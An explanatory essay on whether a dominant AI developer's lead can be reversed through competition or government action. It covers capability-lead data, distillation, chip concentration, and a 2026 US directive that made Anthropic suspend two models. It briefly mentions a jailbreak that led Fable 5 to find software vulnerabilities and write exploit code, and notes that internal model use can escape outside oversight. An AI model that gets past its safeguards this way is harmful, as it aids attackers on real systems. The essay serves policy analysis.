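# Market and Political Reversibility of an AI Developer's Dominance

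## What does it mean for an AI developer's dominance to be reversible?

An AI developer is dominant when it has a lasting lead in capability, sales or strategic importance that is large enough that others must adapt to its decisions. Its dominance is reversible as long as others can still end it. Competitors might do this by building something as good, and a state might do it through law or, as a last resort, the police.

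An invented company, Larkfield, has an AI system that is six months ahead of its nearest rival's. Banks, hospitals and software firms pay to use it. Larkfield's home government also pays for it, and uses it to choose whom to audit for taxes and to sift military intelligence. Who could end Larkfield's lead, and how, depends on what assets the company has and where it keeps them.

Larkfield's system is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so Larkfield guards the weights and sells access to the model over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

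Training and running a model also take compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and few companies control it. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Besides hiring good engineers, a firm that wants to catch Larkfield therefore has to buy chips from much the same suppliers, and perhaps rent data centres from a competitor.

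Larkfield's headquarters, staff and main data centres are all in one country, its host state, and are subject to that country's law and police. Other governments can ban Larkfield's products, fine it or stop buying from it, but they cannot send officers into its headquarters.

### Two routes and their four combinations

Market reversibility is the ability of rivals to catch up with or replace the leading developer by competing. A rival could train a better model, hire away Larkfield's researchers, or offer something nearly as good at a tenth of the price. Nobody has to decide that Larkfield has too much power or prove it in court. But competitors are after profit, so they will leave alone any kind of power that is unprofitable to contest.

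Political reversibility is a state's ability to reduce or end an AI developer's dominance by regulating the company, breaking it up or nationalizing it. A breakup usually means divestiture, a legally required sale or separation of part of the company. Nationalization means the state takes ownership or full control. Unlike market reversibility, political reversibility requires the state to decide to act and then enforce its decision.

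The two routes overlap when the government is a customer. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) describes how the US Department of War designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for operating lethal autonomous weapons. The department then signed a contract with OpenAI for substitute systems. It used state power to make the designation, but it could replace Claude only because a competitor had systems to sell.

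A developer can be open to both routes, to one of them, or to neither.

Suppose first that Larkfield has three well-funded competitors six months behind it, and that its host state has a regulator that can inspect its models and halt a release. Its dominance is then reversible both through the market and politically, and if either check fails, the other remains.

If Larkfield had the same competitors but was based in a country with no law on AI and a government that depends on the company's taxes, only market reversibility would remain. Customers could leave, and a rival might well overtake Larkfield the next year. Until then, nobody could make the company withdraw a dangerous product. The rival that overtook it might be just as free, so competition could change which company is dominant without limiting what the dominant company can do.

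In the opposite case, Larkfield's lead has grown until no rival can finance a competing model, but state inspectors work in its data centres and a statute lets the government take the company over. Its position resembles that of an electricity grid's owner. Few people expect a second grid, and the public relies on the regulator to keep the owner in check. This arrangement can work for a long time, but it depends entirely on one state, which may grow too close to Larkfield or misuse its power over the company.

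In the last case, the rivals have given up, and the government can no longer collect taxes or defend itself without Larkfield's models. An order to shut the models down would hurt the state before it hurt the company. Neither market nor political reversibility remains, even if the statutes have not changed.

These are matters of degree, and a developer can drift from one case to another. The two routes also depend on each other. A ministry can punish a developer more readily if it has a second supplier, and without one it will hesitate even if its lawyers say it can act. Losing market reversibility therefore tends to weaken political reversibility as well.

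### What exactly has to be undone

When people talk about ending a company's dominance, they conflate its lead in capability, its market share, and its power over public decisions. Larkfield has all three, and it could keep any one of them after losing the others.

If a rival releases a model as good as Larkfield's, Larkfield loses its lead in capability that day. But its market share hardly changes, because the hospitals have spent two years fitting their records and staff training around its system, and most will stay. The tax office also continues to use Larkfield's model to choose whom to audit.

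Suppose instead that a court orders Larkfield to sell its consumer business. Larkfield's market share drops sharply, but it keeps its researchers, weights, compute and capability lead unless the court deals with those too. Or suppose the government moves its contracts to a competitor. Larkfield loses its influence over public decisions, but its private customers are unaffected. The competitor gains that influence, so the government has changed which company holds the power without reducing it.

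Power over public decisions is the hardest of these to see, because it need not show up in sales. A developer with a tenth of the market could still have great influence if officials draft regulations with its model. Private institutions can depend on a developer in a similar way. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, ask what recourse a university, hospital or newsroom would have if Anthropic changed what Claude will do after the institution had built essential work around it. They find no answer in the document Anthropic has published to guide Claude's behaviour. Stead and Hobbs treat such dependency as a way for power to become entrenched, separate from a lead in capability. It can arise because a society cannot function without the technology, or because the alternatives have disappeared.

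A remedy therefore has to fit the problem it is meant to solve. For example, a court case about consumer subscriptions does little to help a government that is worried about what the model does in its tax office.

### What political reversal requires

For the host state to reverse Larkfield's dominance, it needs legal authority, information, means of enforcement, the will to act and enough time.

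Officials need legal authority for the particular step they want to take. A competition statute that lets a court block a merger may not give anyone the power to halt the training of a new model. Information is harder to get, because Larkfield holds much of it. Officials need to know which models exist (including unreleased ones), where copies of the weights are, and which public services would fail without the models.

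A state needs information, staff, money, technology, technical skill and, ultimately, force to carry out its decisions. Together, these make up state capacity. If Larkfield ignores an order, someone must be able to enter the data centre and shut the machines down. Someone must also be able to keep the hospitals running the next morning, which may be harder.

A government also needs the political will to act. It can have all the laws and inspectors it needs and still choose not to act because ministers won't accept the consequences, which may include lost tax revenue, angry customers and the fear that a foreign developer will pull ahead.

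Having more of one requirement does not make up for lacking another. More statutes, for example, do not help a regulator that doesn't know what Larkfield is training. If each of the five requirements had an 80% chance of being in place, independently of the others, all five would be in place only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice the requirements are not independent, since a government that is short of information is often short of will too. But the calculation shows how a state that looks strong on every requirement can still be unable to act, and why having powers on paper does not guarantee being able to use them.

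### Reversal time and the window for action

Enough time means enough relative to something else. Reversal time runs from the first sign that someone should undo a developer's dominance to the point where it has been undone. The window for action is the time left before rivals can no longer overtake the developer or the state can no longer compel it. Dominance is reversible by a given route only if

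reversal time < window for action,

with both measured from that first sign.

Suppose officials notice that the hospitals can no longer switch away from Larkfield. They take six months to gather evidence. The trial lasts eighteen months and the appeal another twelve, and Larkfield then needs a year to carry out the court-ordered divestiture. The reversal time is therefore 48 months. If Larkfield will be out of the state's reach after 36 months, the state fails the test by a year, even though it had a good law, brought a sound case and won. To pass, the state would have to speed up its own procedure or keep Larkfield within reach for longer, for instance by making sure a second supplier survives.

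The same test applies to rivals, but the total is the time they need to raise money, secure chips, build a data centre and train a model. A developer's dominance may become irreversible through competition years before it becomes irreversible through politics, or after.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, makes the window especially hard to judge for AI. Suppose Larkfield's models become good enough to double the speed of its research, and the rival's models reach the same point six months later. The rival is still six months behind, but Larkfield now does in six months what used to take it a year, so the distance in capability between them has doubled. If research keeps accelerating at both companies, that distance keeps growing even though the gap in months stays the same. A six-month lead can therefore be harmless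 at one time and decisive at another, which matters when interpreting measurements of real leads in months. Stead and Hobbs distinguish a lead that one company or country builds gradually from one that opens rapidly when AI systems at a single laboratory begin to improve themselves. In the second case, a window that officials had expected to last years could shrink to months.

Nobody can know in advance when an AI developer's dominance will become irreversible, and a government that waits for proof that this is happening may get it too late. Acting early is also risky because the government may break up a company that competitors would have overtaken anyway, and scare off those competitors' investors.

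### Why reversibility matters when judging power

No one can know beforehand whether a dominant developer will use its position well. Reversibility limits the damage if it does not. A society can let Larkfield grow large by making good products, and tolerate some bad decisions, as long as the society can correct them later.

A version of this thought appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have and which it uses in training them. It instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic, and offers questions about process, transparency and accountability for judging whether power is legitimate. Larkfield would pass on process, because Anthropic counts building better products as a fair method. The accountability question reads: "Is the power subject to meaningful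 checks—elections, courts, free press, institutional oversight?"

That wording covers checks on power, but not whether anyone can later undo it. Reversibility is a separate factor that Claude should weigh when judging how bad a harm would be, with "quasi-permanent entrenchment" as the example. The separation is sensible because a company's power can be checked without being reversible, or the other way around. Larkfield might answer to courts and a free press and still have become irreplaceable by the time a judge rules, while a company that escapes all oversight might lose its lead to a rival next month. Anthropic also concedes that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, and asks Claude to consider what checks and balances are meant to prevent, including people abusing power, entrenching themselves and escaping accountability.

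The constitution is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. Klaassen and Schroeder object that the company writes, interprets and revises the principles, and that no outside body can contest the result. They also cite an Anthropic spokesperson who acknowledged that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Training also does not guarantee that a model will follow the constitution. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, would not claim that Claude follows it 100 percent of the time. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) concludes that only public institutions can do what such a document is supposed to do. The accountability question is still worth asking of any developer, including Anthropic, but the checks it lists are all outside the company.

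Anthropic treats reversibility as one consideration among several, but Stead and Hobbs make irreversibility part of their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration. They call concentration extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that situation becomes so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Larkfield, with its six months and its government contracts, is nowhere near this threshold. But the definition is no use as a warning, because by the time a case meets it, there is nothing left to do. A government that wants to keep its options has to watch for earlier losses, such as the last serious rival giving up or the first public service becoming unable to run on anyone else's model.

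The definition covers governments as well as companies. A state able to take over a dominant developer at will could turn the developer's models on its own citizens. It could also punish a developer for refusing to help. The Department of War designated Anthropic for a refusal that concerned surveillance and weapons. Political reversibility is an ability, which a state may use well or badly. The case for giving a state that ability depends on how well elections and courts can check the state.

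## Can rivals catch up with the leading developer?

A state has less reason to act against a dominant developer if competitors are about to overtake it, and courts have relied on competition in AI when choosing remedies. Since 2024, competitors have usually come close to matching the best available model within months, but they have displaced the leading developer much less often.

### How long leads have lasted

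Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they all get nearly everything right, but Epoch can keep adding harder tests to the index.

The method resembles marking an exam in which the students answered different questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve, which has the form

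expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. Epoch fixed the arbitrary scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on it. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon. That horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

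OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each, according to Epoch AI. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so some of the changes may not be real.

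These figures count models, so the lead can pass from one model to another from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI in front for more than six months. By Epoch's release dates and scores, an OpenAI model also led almost continuously from April 2025 to June 2026. The one clear break began in November 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. The seven-week median therefore reflects how often developers release models more than how often the lead passes to another company.

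For much of that time, however, OpenAI's lead was too small to amount to dominance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 47 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. It scored 161.0 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

A leading model can lose its lead quickly. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* ranks that model first of 147 at its release and 55th of 240 roughly a year later. The most recent contest is again between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. The comparison also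 relies on a single test, which OpenAI chose.

### How far behind the followers are

Customers who stopped paying the leading developer could still use open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that these lagged the best closed models by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Since January 2026, the gap has averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

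A follower's lag can be measured in time in two ways. The backward-looking gap, four months here, is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. scaling01 warns in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually quote the first, since the second is a forecast. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower 8 points behind would need roughly seven months to reach today's frontier. The two gaps differ partly because progress comes in jumps, and a leader's newest release can be well above the model that the follower has just matched.

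The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch found open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, and in September about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The true gap may be larger, since developers can tune their models for well-known tests and some evidence suggests open-weight developers do this more. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to the ECI, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. One weakness of the comparison is that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

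Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and comparing countries gives a similar result. Epoch AI finds that US developers built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the US leaders on key benchmarks. Axios treats the release as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink, but it does not refute Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber capabilities. Epoch's October measurement falls at the low end of his range.

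The more important change for the market is in what the followers can sell. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. They judge that newer open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Customers who need only those tasks can use these models instead, even while the followers remain months behind on the hardest ones.

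### How rivals catch up

The cheapest way to catch up is to copy ideas. Researchers publish papers, talk to one another and change employers, and sometimes competitors need only learn that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

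But ideas and people move in both directions. A leader can read an open-weight developer's papers as easily as its rivals can, and it can pay more for staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying therefore narrows the gap only if the followers gain more from it than the leader does.

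A second advantage of coming later is that training a comparable model takes less compute. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, at 149.7, almost level with GPT-5 at 150. It estimates that training took 9.7 × 10^24 arithmetic operations for the DeepSeek model and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. By these estimates, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level about eight and a half months later with roughly a seventh of the compute.

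A follower can also learn from the leader's model by sending it many questions and training a smaller model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

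Distillation preserves less of the original model's ability as the student model gets smaller. On a US mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers targeted but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. A fourfold reduction, for example, would still leave the follower with a 2.5-fold disadvantage.

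The remaining way to catch up is to spend heavily. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it matched the ECI score of OpenAI's o3 from April. Epoch's speculative estimate of the compute behind Grok 4 is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, so xAI seems to have reached the frontier by spending more on compute, without being especially efficient. It later fell behind, and in April 2026 its Grok 4.3 Beta scored about nine points below the leader. Meta gained ground after a large hiring campaign. Its Muse Spark scored 154.6 in April 2026, which was OpenAI's level four months earlier, whereas Meta's Llama 4 Scout had scored only 130.5 a year before. Scout was a small model, so the comparison overstates Meta's progress, but it shows that a rich company can recover from a bad position within about a year.

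### What slows them

Few entrants can spend as much as Meta. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI finds that most of a developer's compute goes to experiments rather than the final training run. A follower cannot skip these experiments by reading about the results. Even if it understood a new technique on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued its own work.

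Rivals with enough money may also be unable to get chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 1,000 when ten firms have equal shares. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

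| Stage of production | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips into one unit | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the circuits | 10,000 |

Customers thus spread their use of frontier models about as widely as they would among nine equal firms, while a single company supplies the most advanced lithography machines. A high index means that a new developer has to join the same queue as the leader, and it will wait longer if the leader has reserved capacity years ahead. The index does not prove that a supplier abuses its position. Developers also have to queue for electricity. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites Ireland, where the energy regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres because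 their demand was growing so rapidly.

Marciniak also describes how these advantages reinforce one another. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Switching costs then keep those customers from leaving. So far this loop has not produced a market with one seller, as Akimitsu's figure for model use shows, although the sellers share the same few cloud and chip suppliers.

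A leader can slow its rivals more directly by not selling its best model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 with restricted access, claiming the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, and planned to extend access through a programme for trusted users. Anthropic restricted access for safety reasons, but doing so also denies competitors the answers they would need for distillation. It also makes the lead harder to measure. For example, Epoch's table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without an ECI score.

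### Does the threat of entry discipline the leader?

Some economists argue that a dominant firm may behave well even without an actual rival. In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig described a market that outsiders can enter and leave without loss. If the only firm in such a market charges too much, an outsider can enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave before the incumbent reacts. The incumbent knows this and keeps its prices near cost. Because the threat of entry is enough to restrain prices, the number of firms in such a market would be a misleading measure of competition.

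The usual example is an air route. An airline that fails on a route can fly its aircraft elsewhere, so it risks little by trying. The theory holds strictly only if a newcomer can use the same technology on the same terms as the incumbent, recover its spending if it leaves, and win customers before the incumbent cuts its prices.

Suppose a newcomer spends $10 billion to compete with Larkfield, our hypothetical dominant developer, and could recover $6 billion by renting out its data centre. The other $4 billion is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover. If Larkfield needs four months to cut its prices, the newcomer must earn $1 billion a month above its running costs during that time to break even. As long as Larkfield's prices would let a newcomer earn less than that, nobody will enter, and Larkfield can keep its excess profit. The threat of entry is weaker when the sunk cost is larger and the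 incumbent reacts faster.

Frontier AI fits each of the theory's conditions badly. Leading developers will soon use data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Another company may rent the buildings and chips, but the developer cannot recover the compute it used for experiments and training, and the resulting model loses value fast, as Gemini 3 Pro's fall to 55th place suggests. The incumbent can also react quickly, because a developer can change its prices in a day. OpenAI set GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, though that cut looks more like a response to Anthropic and other existing competitors than to potential entrants.

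The theory works better for tasks that open-weight models can do. A hosting company can download GLM or Kimi, rent chips, sell access, and stop if the business fails. Fireworks and Together already sell access this way. Axios quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Larkfield could not charge much more than the hosting companies for drafting routine letters. But it could charge what it liked for a task that only its model can do, and a government that needed that task done would have no other supplier.

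### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead has 2^(L/d) times its rival's capability. A three-month lead therefore gives a ratio of 2^(3/d).

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

The four-month row is close to the recent pace. At 14 ECI points a year, the METR time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months if Epoch's early conversion of five points per doubling still holds. "Capability" here means the length of task a model can complete. A model that handles tasks eight times as long won't necessarily bring in eight times the revenue or give its owner eight times the power.

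The rival is three months behind in every row, so faster progress makes the lead more valuable but not permanent. To make it permanent, the leader has to use those three months to pull further ahead or to block the rival.

A leading developer pulls further ahead only if it has an advantage that its rival does not gain on reaching the same level. Suppose Larkfield's model doubles the speed of its research, from one unit of progress a month to two. Its rival builds an equally good model three months later, when Larkfield is six units ahead. If the rival's research also doubles in speed, it stays three months behind indefinitely. But if the rival has less compute on which to run its AI researchers, it might manage only one and a half units a month. A year later, Larkfield would be twelve units ahead and the rival's lag would have doubled to six months, even though both companies have equally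 good tools.

Larkfield could block the rival without doing faster research. It could buy up scarce chip capacity, sign exclusive contracts with large customers, hire the rival's researchers, or keep its best model to itself so that nobody can distil it. On a small scale, several of these are ordinary business decisions. A three-month lead helps Larkfield win over suppliers and staff, who would rather work with the company that is ahead.

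### Is automated research already widening leads?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Growth in the METR time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Automated research probably wasn't the cause, since AI systems contributed little to AI research in early 2024. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

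If AI systems were now improving AI research enough for each better model to produce the next one sooner, the pace of progress should keep rising. Up to its latest trend estimate, Epoch AI instead found steady progress of 14 points a year since September 2024. A newer score of 173, the best in Epoch AI's record for Gemini 3 Pro, is above that trend. It is 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's own score, roughly a year after that model's release. Two scores with margins of error several points wide are weak evidence that the pace has changed, but they are a reason to measure the trend again.

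Automation is advancing faster than this inside the laboratories. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. These figures warrant caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

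AI can automate a large share of research work and still speed up research only modestly. Suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and coding, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time at all, research would only go twice as fast.

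According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring because of the rating. The rating is OpenAI's own risk classification and does not measure how much faster its research now runs. Some of the benefit can also reach other developers, because OpenAI sells the model to subscribers and through its API.

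### Will compute limits and diffusion keep rivals close?

The argument that rivals will stay close starts from the waiting time in that example. If experiments need chips, a leader with a million AI researchers still has to ration its data centres among them. Each further gain in research speed depends on new chips and power stations, which take time to build. Meanwhile, ideas spread, competitors distil any model on sale, and investors fund new attempts. The record since 2024 fits this account. Open-weight models remained three or four months behind on Epoch's general index while the frontier advanced a long way, and several US companies are close enough to take the lead with one good release.

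If compute is the bottleneck, rivals may struggle to catch up because the leading developers have more of it. Epoch AI expects the compute gap between US and Chinese developers to widen in the near term, because US companies are building on an enormous scale while export controls restrict China's supply of chips. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the capability gap may already be widening. Leading developers can also run more copies of the best models on their own research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this made perhaps a noticeable difference but not a decisive one, and it expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

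The two cases differ on whether AI researchers can get around the shortage of compute. If they mostly produce more ideas than anyone can test, leads should remain short. If they learn to design smaller experiments or predict the results of large ones, the half of the project spent waiting for experiments shrinks too, and the company that runs the most AI researchers gains the most. Chinese developers are more at risk of falling behind in this way than Google or Meta, which have compute on the same scale as the leader.

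Current evidence favours the first case, at least for models on sale. The weak point in that case is diffusion, because distillation needs a model that outsiders can query. Epoch's index also depends on outside access to score a model. If a developer used its best system only for its own research, rivals would lose one of their main ways of catching up, and public measurements could continue to show a close race for some time after it had ended.

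## Can a government order a leading developer to stop?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. The order worked within hours, but it applied only to the use of those models. To end Anthropic's lead, the order would also have had to cover the company's model weights and research.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

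At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive about both models. The company had to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

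The directive left US citizens free to use the models, but Anthropic disabled both for every customer that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Neither statement mentions a deadline or grace period. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code.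 If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had a stake in the results, because it was trying to get Fable 5 back on sale when it ran the tests.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government reviewed the Amazon report together. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

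The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four:

- Government testers get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
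- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and compute for joint security research.
- It works with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was already doing some of this, and its announcement mentions no penalty for breaking the commitments. Even so, the government came out of the dispute better informed. Early access lets officials examine a model before hundreds of millions of people depend on it.

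### Was the order lawful?

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. That rule would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own offices. Using a model over the internet is less clearly an export, because the customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. Earlier Commerce Department guidance on cloud computing generally distinguished using software remotely from exporting it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

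Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. In its statements, Anthropic described negotiations but no lawsuit, and it had little reason to sue once the controls were gone. No court therefore ruled on whether the Commerce Department had the authority it claimed, so the question remains open for the next developer that receives such a letter.

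### What the order did not reach

Anthropic lost about 19 days of Fable 5 sales because of the directive, but it kept the model. Neither statement mentions handing over weights, deleting them or halting a training run. Anthropic also continued to work with Fable 5 during the suspension, since it had to test the model against the Amazon technique and fit the new classifier to it.

The ban on foreign employees could have done more harm to research. Anthropic has not said how many of its researchers lost access or which projects they had to leave. But even if the company had done no research at all for those 19 days, it would have fallen behind by 14 × 19/365 ≈ 0.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent pace of 14 points a year. That is well within the margin of error of a single score. DW reports that the government also asked Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, to release GPT-5.6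 only to vetted partners.

Anthropic carried out the order itself, so the government did not need anyone in a data centre that evening. The company had good reasons to obey, because its headquarters and leaders are in the United States and it sells Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which the government could also have ordered to cut access. The episode is strong evidence that a cooperative developer can withdraw a product quickly, but much weaker evidence about a developer that refuses.

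If the government ordered Larkfield to stop using its best model for its own research, it would have to trust the company to comply or send inspectors into its data centres. Customers notice within minutes when a product goes offline, but outsiders would not be able to tell whether an internal model was still running. The June case did not test an order of this kind, which would restrict the research behind Larkfield's lead.

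### The Pentagon's demand

Earlier in the year, the Department of War had instead wanted Anthropic to provide more service with fewer conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the department was using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, under a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

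In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons.

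Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department's systems, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out.

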